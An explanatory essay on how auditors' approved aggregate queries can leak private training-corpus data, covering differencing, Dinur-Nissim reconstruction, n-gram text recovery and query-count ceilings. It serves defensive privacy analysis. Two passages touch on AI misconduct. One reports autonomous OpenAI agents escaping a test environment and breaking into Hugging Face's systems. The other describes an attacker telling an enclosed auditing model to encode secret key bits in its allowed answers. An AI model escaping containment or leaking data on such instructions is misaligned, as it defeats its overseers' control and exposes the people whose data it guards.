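# Leakage of private training data through approved aggregate queries

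## How an outside auditor queries a private training corpus, and what can leak

A training corpus is the collection of documents or conversations that a developer uses to train a language model. Most developers keep theirs private, but an outside auditor can still learn about a private corpus by remote query. The auditor writes a question, usually as a short program, and the developer approves it and runs it on its own machines. The auditor receives only a count, an average, a summary or a yes-or-no answer. Such a question is called an approved aggregate query. It is "aggregate" because the result describes many records together.

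The method lets outsiders check what went into a model without reading the training documents. But each answer reveals a fact about the corpus, and someone who collects enough answers may work out things the developer never meant to release. Census offices and medical database operators publish similar statistics, and they faced this problem long before AI developers did.

### The EleutherAI and OpenMined demonstration

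OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes one trial of the method in some detail. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data without copying it, ran the trial with the AI research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a non-public corpus of more than 200,000 documents. Most of it was ordinary web text, but the rest included a set from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, with a great deal of information about certain biological agents. The auditor wanted to know whether a model trained on this corpus would have had access to dangerous biological knowledge. Because this was a test of the method, the partners used three fairly benign agents in place of more dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

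The auditor began with mock data, which are invented records in the same format as the corpus. The auditor used them to learn what could be queried, wrote the analysis in ordinary Python, and ran it on the mock data until it worked. The auditor then submitted the code to the developer, EleutherAI, which could read it, ask for changes or approve it. After approval, the code ran on the real corpus. EleutherAI's staff reviewed the output, then released a summary of the results without the documents.

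The example code, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), separates the auditor from the corpus using two servers with an air gap between them. The auditor can reach the "low side", which holds only fake data. The corpus is on the "high side", inside the developer's network, and a representative of the developer carries approved results across the gap.

The query was a keyword search using TF-IDF, a scoring method that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document and the rarer it is in the corpus. Because the partners knew which documents were relevant, they could measure precision (the share of returned documents that concerned the agent) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the search found).

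| Search term | Share of corpus returned | Roughly, in documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 20 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 60 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 60 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

EleutherAI puts the total number of flagged documents at roughly 60. The shares in the table add up to about 140, so the two figures agree only if many documents matched more than one term. About nine in ten of the documents returned by the search for "RSV" had nothing to do with the virus. An auditor who reported that count as a finding would have overstated the number of relevant documents about fivefold. However, the partners only wanted to know whether the corpus contained the agents at all, and an imprecise search is often enough to answer that.

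The published table reveals much more than one yes-or-no answer. If the corpus held between 200,000 and 210,000 documents, the share in the row for "subtilis", which rounds to 0.01%, means that between 10 and 31 documents were returned. Within that range, precision can round to 0.79 only if the number returned was 14, 19, 24, 28 or 29. Recall has the same value as precision, which at this size means that the number of relevant documents equals the number returned. A reader can therefore work out that the corpus held one of those five numbers of documents about the bacterium. Nothing was at stake in this demonstration, and the partners published the figures on purpose. But the row looks like a harmless performance statistic, even though a few minutes of arithmetic narrow the count to five possibilities.

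Only human judgement protected the data here. The partners describe no random noise in the results and no cap on the number of questions. Earlier pilots with the same software, at the video platform Dailymotion and at LinkedIn, also used technical limits, according to a UK government case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. Four outside researchers queried logs from the two companies' recommendation systems under differential privacy, which mathematically limits what results can reveal about any one record. The software enforced a privacy budget set by the data owner.

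*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the process these projects share. The researcher proposes questions, the owner approves them, and the researcher gets the answers "without learning anything else" about the owner's systems. Beers and Toner conclude that owners can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Their conclusion is right about the raw data, which stay where they are, but it doesn't account for what a reader can infer from the answers. No arrangement of servers can prevent that inference. Beers and Toner do point out that in every deployment up to then the owner could turn down any question. This is a strong safeguard, but to use it well, the owner has to recognise which questions are dangerous.

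### Why developers withhold the corpus and auditors ask for it

Developers have several reasons for refusing to hand over a copy of a training corpus. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a corpus is expensive to put together, especially the parts that depend on human feedback, and that it may contain private or harmful material. A company that trains on posts or videos from its own services also holds data that its rivals cannot get, and privacy law such as the EU's GDPR may restrict sharing it. The paper also gives a less respectable reason, which is that secrecy helps a developer defend itself against copyright claims. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, add that access might expose a developer that knowingly trained on illegally collected data. An audit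 should keep a stranger's medical history hidden from the auditor, but it is much less clear that it should hide evidence of wrongdoing.

Developers disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually, found that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies as growing more restrictive about their data as competition increases.

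The usual alternative is to query the finished model, which for some purposes tells an auditor too little. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing figures in typeset documents. This is less impressive if the corpus included many such drawings of animals, as it may have. Without access to the corpus, an auditor cannot easily tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or adapted something from its training data. Similarly, test scores mean little if the test questions were in the corpus. Some audits also concern the corpus itself, such as a search for illegal images or personal data.

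*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to have deep access to non-public information, through secure environments where privacy or security requires them. The experimental evidence for this is suggestive. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much the data contributed. In their own experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access to a model's internals can bring diminishing returns, and that a fairness audit gained more from extra queries and computing power.

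Developers and auditors are still arguing over the terms of access, which already include pre-approved questions in at least one case. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

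How much an auditor needs to ask depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor looking for a copyright violation may only need to ask whether the corpus contains a particular item. Bucknall and colleagues judge that such queries are probably not enough for a wide search for harmful content, where the auditor does not know beforehand what to look for. That kind of audit needs many questions, each based on the answers before it, which is also how an attacker would want to query the corpus.

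### What can leak, and to whom

The most obvious secret is the text of the records, such as a sentence from a private conversation or a page of an unpublished manuscript. Even if nobody releases the text, a reconstruction attack can work back from released answers to the records behind them. A developer can also choose to share text. When the keyword search missed some relevant documents, OpenMined suggested that a developer might send back small samples so that the auditor could see why. That would help the auditor, but the developer would no longer be releasing only aggregates.

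Whether a record is in the corpus can be secret even when its text is not. A publisher knows the text of its own novel and wants to know only whether the corpus contains it. If a corpus consists of conversations with people in debt, learning that someone's conversation is in it reveals that the person was in debt. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record is in the corpus.

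Queries can also reveal which sources the developer used, in what proportions, and what it filtered out. Learning such a fact about the corpus as a whole is called property inference, and an outsider can do it without learning anything about any single document. A rule that perfectly protects individual records can therefore fail to hide these choices.

Courts are now considering how much such choices are worth. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has sued to stop it. According to a filing quoted in MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026), xAI's trade secrets include how much data it uses, where it gets the data and what its datasets contain. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law for the time being. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI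 Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the judge criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal much. If xAI has found a clever way to filter data, it can say that it filters without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. This argument is persuasive for a summary that the developer writes itself, but it applies poorly to an audit, where the auditor chooses the questions. An auditor can ask what share of the corpus comes from one website, or how document lengths are distributed near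 a suspected cut-off.

None of these leaks requires access to the trained model. Models also leak training data when they repeat passages they have memorised, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) is one of many studies of how to measure that. The two problems share some vocabulary, notably "membership inference", but they need different remedies. A model will go on repeating memorised passages after its developer stops answering an auditor's queries, and answering too many queries can expose a corpus even if the model never repeats any of it.

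A dishonest auditor is the most capable adversary, because they write the code and can choose each question based on earlier answers. A competitor who reads the published results cannot choose the questions, but knows the business and can use a stray percentage that would mean nothing to a layperson. Popular AI reports xAI's argument that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Several auditors may also pool their answers and piece together private information, even if each stays within the developer's limits.

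Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the threat model for a pilot in which outside researchers received aggregate results about conversations with its model Claude. The threat model assumes an outsider who knows the whole method and has every published result. It gives little weight to a malicious researcher, because Anthropic's staff review the design of each study and run the query themselves, first on public data. It also gives little weight to someone combining studies, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. Anthropic says it would reconsider this if it ran several studies on one sample. That is the normal situation with a training corpus, because the corpus behind a given model is fixed. Every auditor queries the same records, so the answers can be combined.

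### Differencing

The simplest attack subtracts one count from another. Suppose an auditor asks how many documents in the corpus mention bankruptcy, and the answer is 4,183. The auditor then asks for the same count, excluding documents signed with a certain username, and the answer is 4,182. Both counts are large enough to pass a rule against releasing small counts, but together they show that exactly one document in the corpus is signed with that username and mentions bankruptcy.

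In general, let *c(q)* be the number of documents that satisfy a condition *q*, and let *x* be one particular document. Then

*c(q)* − *c(q, leaving out x)* = 1 if *x* is in the corpus and satisfies *q*, and 0 otherwise.

In differencing, the auditor counts the documents that meet a condition *q*, counts them again with document *x* excluded, and subtracts the second count from the first. A result of 0 is ambiguous, because *x* may be missing from the corpus or may merely fail the condition. To test for presence alone, the auditor can choose a *q* that every document meets. Once the auditor knows that *x* is present, each new condition reveals one more fact about it, such as whether it mentions a divorce, a particular hospital or a particular name. Repeating these queries takes the auditor from membership inference to reconstruction of the text.

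A developer can refuse a query that names a user, but it will have more trouble with a condition that identifies the same person indirectly, such as "written in Welsh and about beekeeping" when the auditor happens to know that only one author fits. Data can leak even when the auditor is honest. Suppose a developer answers the same audit question every quarter and, between two audits, deletes one conversation at the user's request. If nothing else has changed and the count falls by one, anyone who knows about the deletion learns that the deleted conversation matched the question.

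Withholding small counts does not always protect them, because readers can sometimes work them out from the other figures. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The figure for high frustration is withheld, but it must be one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only when it leads to facts about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That seems reasonable for anonymous conversations, but less so when the reader already suspects whose conversation it is.

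Differencing is hard to police because each query is acceptable on its own, and private data leaks only when the two answers are combined. The queries may come from different auditors in different years. To catch differencing by inspection, a developer would have to compare each new query with every answer it had ever given. A hundred released counts make 4,950 pairs, and an attacker can combine more than two counts at a time.

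## Reconstructing records from counts: the theory

Differencing recovers one fact at a time, but counts over overlapping groups can reveal many at once, even if no query concerns a single document.

Take a corpus of four documents, where the secret is whether each one contains somebody's home address. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that the secret is a list of four bits with sixteen possible values. An auditor learns three counts:

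- Of documents 1 and 2, one contains an address.
- Of documents 2 and 3, both do.
- Of documents 1 and 4, neither does.

The first count cuts the sixteen possibilities to eight. The second shows that documents 2 and 3 contain addresses, which means that document 1 doesn't, leaving only document 4 uncertain. The third shows that document 4 doesn't contain one either. The auditor has recovered the secret, 0, 1, 1, 0, using only counts over two or more documents.

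The three counts do not always determine every bit. If all three had been 1, two lists would fit them: 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. The auditor would not know any single bit, but would know that documents 1 and 3 have the same bit and that documents 2 and 4 have the opposite one. An auditor who had written document 1 would know its bit and could fill in the other three. Anyone else would need one more count, over documents 1 and 3.

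### The Dinur-Nissim theorems

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how much error in the counts is needed to stop an attacker from recovering nearly the whole database. In their model, the database is a list of *n* secret bits. The attacker chooses a subset of the list and receives the number of 1s in it, with an error of at most *E*. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates their two main results, and a draft textbook chapter, *What is Aggregate?* (2021), adds explicit constants.

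In the first result, the attacker gets an answer for every subset, then looks for a list of bits whose count over each subset is within *E* of the released answer. At least one such list exists, because the true list meets this condition. Any list that meets it is provably wrong in at most 4*E* places.

The proof starts with any list that fits the released answers. Let *S* be the set of documents for which the list has 0 but the truth is 1. The true count over *S* is the size of *S*, while the list's count is 0. Both counts are within *E* of the same released answer, so they differ by at most 2*E*, and *S* has at most 2*E* members. The same argument limits the documents for which the list has 1 and the truth is 0, so the list has at most 4*E* mistakes in total. The attacker doesn't need to know which documents are in *S*, because asking about every subset includes asking about *S*.

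If every answer may be wrong by up to 5% of *n*, the attacker still gets at least 80% of the bits right, compared with about half by random guessing. To hold the attacker to 60%, a developer would have to let some answers be wrong by 10% of the corpus, which would make them useless for most purposes.

However, this attack needs 2^*n* counts. For 40 documents that is about a trillion. For the 200,000 documents in EleutherAI's test corpus, the number of counts has more than 60,000 digits.

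The second result needs far fewer counts. The attacker asks only about random subsets, each chosen by tossing a coin for every document. According to *What is Aggregate?*, 20*n* such counts are enough, and any list that fits them will almost certainly have at most 256*E*² wrong entries.

The square arises because mistakes partly cancel. If a candidate list is wrong in *m* places, some of its mistakes raise the count over a random subset and others lower it, and the net error is typically at least about the square root of *m*. If *m* is 256*E*² or more, each random count has at least a one-in-ten chance of ruling the candidate out, so the chance that it survives all 20*n* counts is below 1 in 2^(2*n*). There are only 2^*n* candidates, so the chance that any candidate with that many mistakes survives is below 1 in 2^*n*.

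For a corpus of 200,000 documents and four million random counts, the guarantee works out as follows:

| Largest error in any count | Most bits the attacker can get wrong | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6,400 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 25,600 | 12.8% |
| 20 | 102,400 | 51.2% |

At an error of 20, the guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. The constants are loose, according to the chapter, so a real attack could tolerate more error. In general, the attack works when the error is well below the square root of *n*, about 447 here.

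### Finding the list by linear programming

The second theorem shows that any list that fits is nearly right, but the attacker still has to find one, and nobody can try 2^200,000 lists. Linear programming gets round this. It is a standard method for choosing the values of many unknowns subject to constraints that involve only sums and multiples of them. The attack has five steps:

1. Ask for counts over many random subsets, and write *a* for the answer to each.
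2. Give every document an unknown *x*, which may take any value from 0 to 1, including fractions.
3. For each subset, require the sum of its unknowns to lie between *a* − *E* and *a* + *E*.
4. Have a solver find values that meet all these requirements at once. If *E* is unknown, the solver can look for the values that make the largest discrepancy as small as possible.
5. Round each value to 0 or 1.

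Allowing fractions lets a solver find a solution in time that grows only moderately with *n*. But if more than one set of bits fits the answers, the solver can't determine which is correct. When all three counts were 1, for example, it could return one half for every document, which satisfies every requirement but gives the attacker no information. With enough random counts, and errors well below the square root of *n*, the fractions are close enough to the truth that rounding them gives the right bit for nearly every document.

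No attack that uses this many counts can tolerate much more error. *What is Aggregate?* shows this with a developer who draws a random fifth of the documents, answers every question from that sample and multiplies by five. The answers are wrong by only slightly more than the square root of *n*, but the attacker can only guess about the documents outside the sample and gets about 40% of all the bits wrong. This prevents reconstruction but does not protect the documents in the sample. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to warn that preventing reconstruction is not the same as preserving privacy.

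*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) shows that a developer also gains little protection by giving a few wildly false answers. The attacker asks for sums with random weights and has the solver minimise the total discrepancy over all the answers, rather than the largest single discrepancy. This favours the true list because it fits poorly only on the false answers, while a wrong list fits poorly on nearly all the answers. The method works as long as fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are false, however the developer chooses the false ones. Above that threshold, a developer who tailors the false answers to the questions can make the solver return any list they choose.

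Such tailoring takes effort, and if the developer instead chooses which answers to falsify without looking at the questions, the method still works when nearly half of the answers are false. An attacker with unlimited computing power needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. If fewer than half are accurate, that attacker can still produce a short list of candidates, one of which is nearly right.

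One version of the attack uses only weighted sums with weights of +1 and −1. Anyone can get such a sum from two ordinary counts, by subtracting the count outside a subset from the count inside it, so an auditor would not have to ask for weighted sums directly. The attack would still work if one answer in five were false, though an audit with that many false answers would be of little use to an honest auditor.

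### What a secret bit is in a corpus

In a corpus, a secret bit can be any yes-or-no fact about a document, such as whether it mentions a diagnosis or came from a particular website. It can also record whether a document is in the corpus at all. Suppose a publisher has a list of 10,000 novels and asks how many titles from various parts of the list are in the corpus. Each novel's secret bit is 1 if the corpus contains it. Cohen and colleagues point out that reconstruction then amounts to membership inference. The *n* in the theorems is 10,000 here, even if the corpus holds billions of documents.

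In the theorems, the attacker's baseline is a coin toss, which suits a secret that is true of about half the documents. Most secrets in a corpus are rarer. If 60 documents in 200,000 concern a dangerous pathogen, guessing "no" every time produces only 60 mistakes, so a guarantee of at most 256 mistakes is useless. But rarity also helps the attacker. Dwork and colleagues connect their method to compressed sensing, which recovers a signal that is mostly zeros from a small number of measurements. With exact answers, the number of measurements needed depends mainly on how many 1s the list contains and only weakly on its length.

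All these attacks require the attacker to pick out subsets of documents. In the original model, the attacker names the entries directly. A real query selects documents by properties such as language, date, length or the words they contain. Even ordinary properties can isolate one author when combined, as when a query selects documents in Welsh that mention beekeeping.

Cohen and colleagues restate the theory for an attacker who knows some identifying facts about every record and can select records only by those facts, not by name. The results still hold if no two records match on all the known facts. If two do, no query can separate them, and the attacker learns only their combined total.

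Documents are easy to tell apart, because almost any long text contains a sequence of words that appears nowhere else. A program can also apply a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random. Counting only the documents whose number is even selects an arbitrary half of the corpus, even if the attacker has seen none of it. As Dwork and colleagues describe it, the attacker would end up with a table of hash values, each with a secret bit beside it. If the attacker later comes across one of the documents, they can compute its hash and look up the bit. But a developer can't simply ban hash functions from submitted code, because honest auditors use them to draw random samples.

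A few broad counts reveal far less. A count over 200,000 documents has 200,001 possible values, so ten of them can distinguish at most about 2^176 cases, while the secret bits have 2^200,000 possible arrangements. A breakdown by language also reveals little, because it puts each document in exactly one group, and combining groups only produces larger ones. Cohen and colleagues list histograms of this kind among the queries that a data owner can protect with errors well below the square root of *n*, along with thresholds, such as the number of documents longer than a given length. Queries that combine several properties are more dangerous because they give an auditor many overlapping subsets to work with. For example, an auditor could count the documents that are in Welsh, date from August and mention a bank, and then vary each condition.

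### Rebuilding passages from word-sequence counts

Some aggregates describe the text itself. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, and an *n*-gram table records how often each sequence occurs. Researchers commonly use such tables to study or model language, and an auditor might reasonably ask for one. (Here *n* is the length of the sequence, not the number of documents.)

Suppose a developer releases the table of two-word sequences for one short document, and each of these occurs once:

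"Ann owes", "owes 900", "900 to", "to Bob", "Bob and", "and Cal", "Cal owes", "owes 40", "40 to", "to Dee".

"Ann" is the only word that never comes second, so the document must begin with it. The next word is "owes", but after that the table allows either 900 or 40. Two texts use every pair exactly once:

- Ann owes 900 to Bob and Cal owes 40 to Dee.
- Ann owes 40 to Bob and Cal owes 900 to Dee.

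A reader learns the amounts of the two debts and who owes whom, but not which amount goes with which debt. A table of three-word sequences would also show this, because it would include either "Ann owes 900" or "Ann owes 40".

Gallé and Tealdi (2015), in *Reconstructing Textual Documents from n-grams*, treated this puzzle as a graph problem. Each pair in a table of word pairs becomes an arrow from its first word to its second. A possible text is a path that follows each arrow exactly as many times as its pair appears in the counts. Where a word has only one continuation, the path is forced. If the path returns to a word that has different continuations, several texts may fit, and their number grows very quickly as words repeat.

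Even a simple table can have more than one solution. "Rose is a rose is a rose" and "is a rose is a rose is" produce the same table of word pairs. Gallé, in a blog post about the work, uses the first as an example of a text that its pairs determine completely, but this is true only if the reader knows where the text starts.

For a long document, an attacker usually cannot tell which of the possible texts is the original. Gallé and Tealdi therefore looked for passages that appear in every possible text, and so must be in the original. Their method uses two rules to join arrows until no more joins are certain. They tested it on books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and recovered passages averaging 55 words from tables of five-word sequences. The longest passage had 650 words.

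Removing rare sequences from the tables, a natural precaution, made little difference. Adding a small number of invented sequences worked much better, and the altered tables were still nearly as good for building a language model. They would be less suitable for an audit, because an auditor checking whether a phrase is in the corpus could get a false yes.

These results come from tables of books. In a table that pools millions of documents, common phrases would have many more continuations, making long passages harder to reconstruct. But a rare name or an account number may still have only one continuation. A rule that releases a sequence only if it occurs in many different documents should remove most of these rare sequences, though Gallé and Tealdi's experiment does not test such a rule on a pooled corpus.

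When several texts fit, an attacker can choose the most plausible. Fillmore, Goldberg and Zhu (2008), in *Document Recovery from Bag-of-Word Indices*, did this with even less information. In some tests they had only the number of times each word occurred, and they used word-sequence statistics from the web to find a likely order. They recovered the medical sentence "She also had some breathlessness" exactly.

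A longer sentence shows the danger of trusting such results. It described a man who was not wearing a helmet and was unconscious when paramedics arrived. Given full word counts, the method rearranged the sentence but kept both facts. When the researchers removed common words from the index, the method produced a man who wore a helmet and was not unconscious. The language models of 2026 judge plausible text far better than the statistical methods of 2008, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a plausible sentence can still be false. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) rebuilds hidden documents from recovered word sequences and has the same problem. Where the path through those sequences branches, its method favours longer and plausible reconstructions that may be incorrect.

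### Do several solutions protect the data?

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) thinks that researchers have overstated the danger of privacy attacks in general. He accepts that the Dinur-Nissim framework is insightful, but argues that it does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, because several databases, or even a very large number of them, may be compatible with the same answers.

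He is right that many sets of answers fit several lists, as with the debts of Ann and Cal. But the theorems show that every list that fits is close to the truth, so an attacker who picks the wrong one makes few mistakes. The objection applies when the answers are too few, too inaccurate or too broad for the theorems to hold.

Even then, the solutions may agree on the facts that matter. *What is Aggregate?* gives an invented census table in which three men have a median age of 30 and a mean age of 34. If we assume only that nobody is older than 122, there are 317,750 possible sets of ages. The median and mean reduce these to 31. A reader still can't tell which set is right, but knows that one man is exactly 30 and that the oldest is between 42 and 72.

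A developer could count the possible originals before releasing anything. *When is String Reconstruction using de Bruijn Graphs Hard?* (2025) provides a way to do this for text, to support schemes that leave at least a chosen number of them. It also proves that finding the original from a sequence graph is computationally hard in general. Neither result gives the person in the document much assurance of privacy. Both texts that fit the table of debts, for example, reveal that Ann owes Bob money, so having more than one possible original doesn't always hide a private fact. *What is Aggregate?* also notes that general-purpose solvers often succeed on reconstruction problems that are intractable in the worst case.

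Domingo-Ferrer's other argument is that an attacker has no objective way to tell whether a reconstruction is genuine. The argument is fairly strong for data recovered from trained models, which is the case he discusses. But an attacker who works from counts can test a reconstruction by setting aside some of the answers, building a list from the rest, and checking whether the list predicts the answers set aside. A list that passes this test may still be wrong about any particular document, so the attacker can be confident about the corpus as a whole but unsure about one person.

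No real auditor asks for millions of counts over random subsets, and a person reviewing each query would refuse them, but software might approve them. Cohen and colleagues cite work showing that ordinary combinations of attributes can replace random subsets, and some of these researchers had attacked Diffix, a commercial query system designed to resist reconstruction. For the 2010 US census, the attackers chose no queries and worked from tables that the Census Bureau had already published.

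### Applying the theorems to an audit

The theorems show that no scheme for rounding or altering answers can keep every count accurate to well within the square root of *n*, answer an unlimited number of well-chosen questions and still protect the secret bits. A developer has to restrict the number of answers, their accuracy or the kinds of question. Dwork and colleagues point out that a published table is open to the same attack if readers can use it to compute accurate answers to too many questions.

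The theorems don't establish a safe number of questions. Ten counts cannot reveal 200,000 independent bits, but two can expose one document by differencing. A large error is also not enough on its own, as the example of the random fifth shows. Protecting each record requires noise calibrated to the questions, which comes with a separate guarantee.

How much this affects an auditor depends on what they want to know. In a corpus of a billion documents, the square root of *n* is about 32,000, or 0.003% of the total. An error of that size would hardly matter to an auditor who wants to know what share of the corpus is in Spanish. But the search in EleutherAI's corpus was for about 60 documents in 200,000, where the square root is 447, so an error that large would be about seven times the count itself.

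## How much yes-or-no answers can reveal

A developer worried about attacks that exploit counts can answer only yes or no. That may be all an auditor needs, for example to learn whether a corpus contains material on a dangerous pathogen. Because the answers are so short, the developer can also calculate in advance the most that a set of them can reveal.

### The ceiling

Suppose an auditor asks *K* questions, and each answer can take one of *A* values. There are *A* possible answers to the first question, *A* × *A* possible pairs of answers to the first two, and *A*^*K* possible sequences for the whole set. If two corpora would produce the same sequence, the auditor cannot tell them apart. The answers can therefore sort all possible corpora into at most *A*^*K* groups, and the information they carry, in bits, is at most

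log2(*A*^*K*) = *K* × log2(*A*).

A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. The auditor can't exceed this limit by basing each question on earlier answers, because the choice of question uses no information about the corpus beyond those answers.

The number of possible answer sequences also limits an attacker's chance of guessing a secret. The attacker can prepare one guess for each sequence, which makes at most *A*^*K* guesses. If the secret is equally likely to be any of *N* values, the attacker's chance of guessing it correctly is at most *A*^*K* divided by *N*.

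### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, designed an audit around this ceiling. A language model reads the private files and answers the auditor's questions about them. It runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it ran and keeps the data hidden from the machine's operator. A session works as follows:

1. The developer signs a ticket that fixes how many questions the auditor may ask, for example 40, and how often the enclosed model may consult the files for each question, for example 50 times.
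2. The enclosed model starts, and the hardware signs a statement of which program is running. The developer and the auditor both check this statement.
3. The developer computes a hash of every file and hands over the list. If the developer alters a file during the audit, its hash no longer matches and the session stops.
4. The auditor's own language model breaks a broad question into narrow ones and sends them one at a time.
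5. The enclosed model lists, searches and reads files until it reaches an answer. A filter lets out only one of four words: true, false, unsure or error.
6. The auditor gets the signed answer with no explanation. At the end, the developer receives an encrypted log of the questions and the model's reasoning, which it could later show to a court.

Each answer is one of four options and so carries at most two bits, which means a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. After one session, an attacker's chance of guessing a random 256-bit key is at most 1 in 2^176. Rowstron concludes that the cap prevents attackers from extracting such keys or model weights.

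Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers, treating their public code as private. The auditor had five broad questions about each repository, such as whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from it. With the correct paper, the auditor concluded that the code fully implemented 18 of the 21 systems, and it found good evidence for the results of 19. Rowstron inspected the exceptions and agreed with the auditor. One repository, for example, lacked the main components that its paper described. When Rowstron paired each repository with a wrong paper, the auditor answered no to both questions for all 21.

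The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was of production quality, so changing the paper should have made no difference. Yet 18 of those 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20%, which is correct only if the total includes the answers about the papers. A coding assistant with full access to the files also disputed 11 of the original answers, and in one case found no sign of the insecure cryptography that the audit had reported. Yes-or-no answers seem reliable here for plain questions of fact, but much less so for questions of judgement.

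The test provides little evidence about security. Rowstron emulated the trusted execution environment on an ordinary computer, and the system sent file contents to Google's Gemini model outside that environment because smaller models that fit inside perform worse. The 80-bit ceiling limits what the auditor learns, but not what the company running the outside model learns. It also covers only the answers, and response times can reveal information too. Rowstron suggests making response times constant but did not implement this.

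The audits used between 23 and 54 narrow questions each, with a median of 36. Seven of the 21 used more than 40, so the suggested cap would have cut off a third of these honest audits if each had been run in a single session. A much tighter cap would have stopped many more.

### Sessions and colluding auditors add up

The ceiling applies to one session. The simplest way to steal a key is to ask whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. A 256-bit key takes 256 true-or-false answers, or seven sessions of up to 40 answers each. Seven auditors with one session each could do the same by pooling their answers.

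An attacker could stop earlier. Six sessions give 240 bits of the key, leaving 65,536 possibilities for the other 16. If the attacker can test a key, for example on a file that it unlocks, a computer can quickly try them all.

An attacker could also use the two spare answers to get two bits from each question, by telling the enclosed model to answer "true" if the next two bits are 00, "false" for 01, "unsure" for 10 and "error" for 11. If the model complies, extracting the key takes only 128 questions, or four sessions. A developer who treats "unsure" and "error" as harmless failures would estimate the leak at half its actual size.

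The total number of bits released over the life of the corpus to everyone who might pool them is therefore what matters. Deleting the enclosed model's memory after each session, as Rowstron's system does, prevents an attack in one session from influencing the next, but the auditor still has the earlier answers.

### The value of a bit

The ceiling limits how many bits leave but not how sensitive they are. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^20 cases, or about a million. The game Twenty Questions works on this principle, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to explain how questions can replace long messages. If an auditor knows that exactly one person on a list of a million has a conversation in the corpus, twenty questions can identify that person. Each question asks whether the person is in one half of the names that remain.

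The same method can find several items. Suppose the corpus contains 10 of the 10,000 novels on a publisher's list. The publisher can ask whether the corpus contains any novel on the list, then whether it contains any from the first half, and keep halving until one title is left. Each novel takes at most 15 questions to find. A final question about the remaining titles confirms that there are no more, making at most 151 questions in all, compared with 10,000 if the publisher asked about each title separately. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer than 112, because there are more than 2^111 ways to choose ten titles from 10,000.

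An auditor can also recover exact counts from yes-or-no answers by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In a corpus of 200,000 documents, the auditor can first ask whether more than 100,000 mention bankruptcy, then move the threshold to the middle of the remaining range after each answer. This gives the exact count after at most 18 questions, so refusing to release counts slows their recovery but does not prevent it.

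Restricting auditors to a few simple forms of question gives little protection either. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) considers a player who may ask only whether a hidden number is below some value or equal to it. The player can always find the number using, on average, at most one more question than the entropy, which is the average information in the secret, measured in bits. Thresholds and exact matches are also among the most natural questions in an audit.

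A single yes-or-no answer can reveal whether the corpus contains a particular novel, if a publisher asks about it, or a particular person's conversation. A cap on the number of queries can't prevent this unless the cap is zero.

The average information in an answer, measured in bits, can make a question look almost harmless even when one of the possible answers would reveal a lot about a person. Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone's conversation is in a corpus about debt, and asks whether it is. The answer will almost certainly be no, so on average it carries only about 0.01 bits. But a yes would take the acquaintance from near-certainty that the conversation is absent to knowing that it is there.

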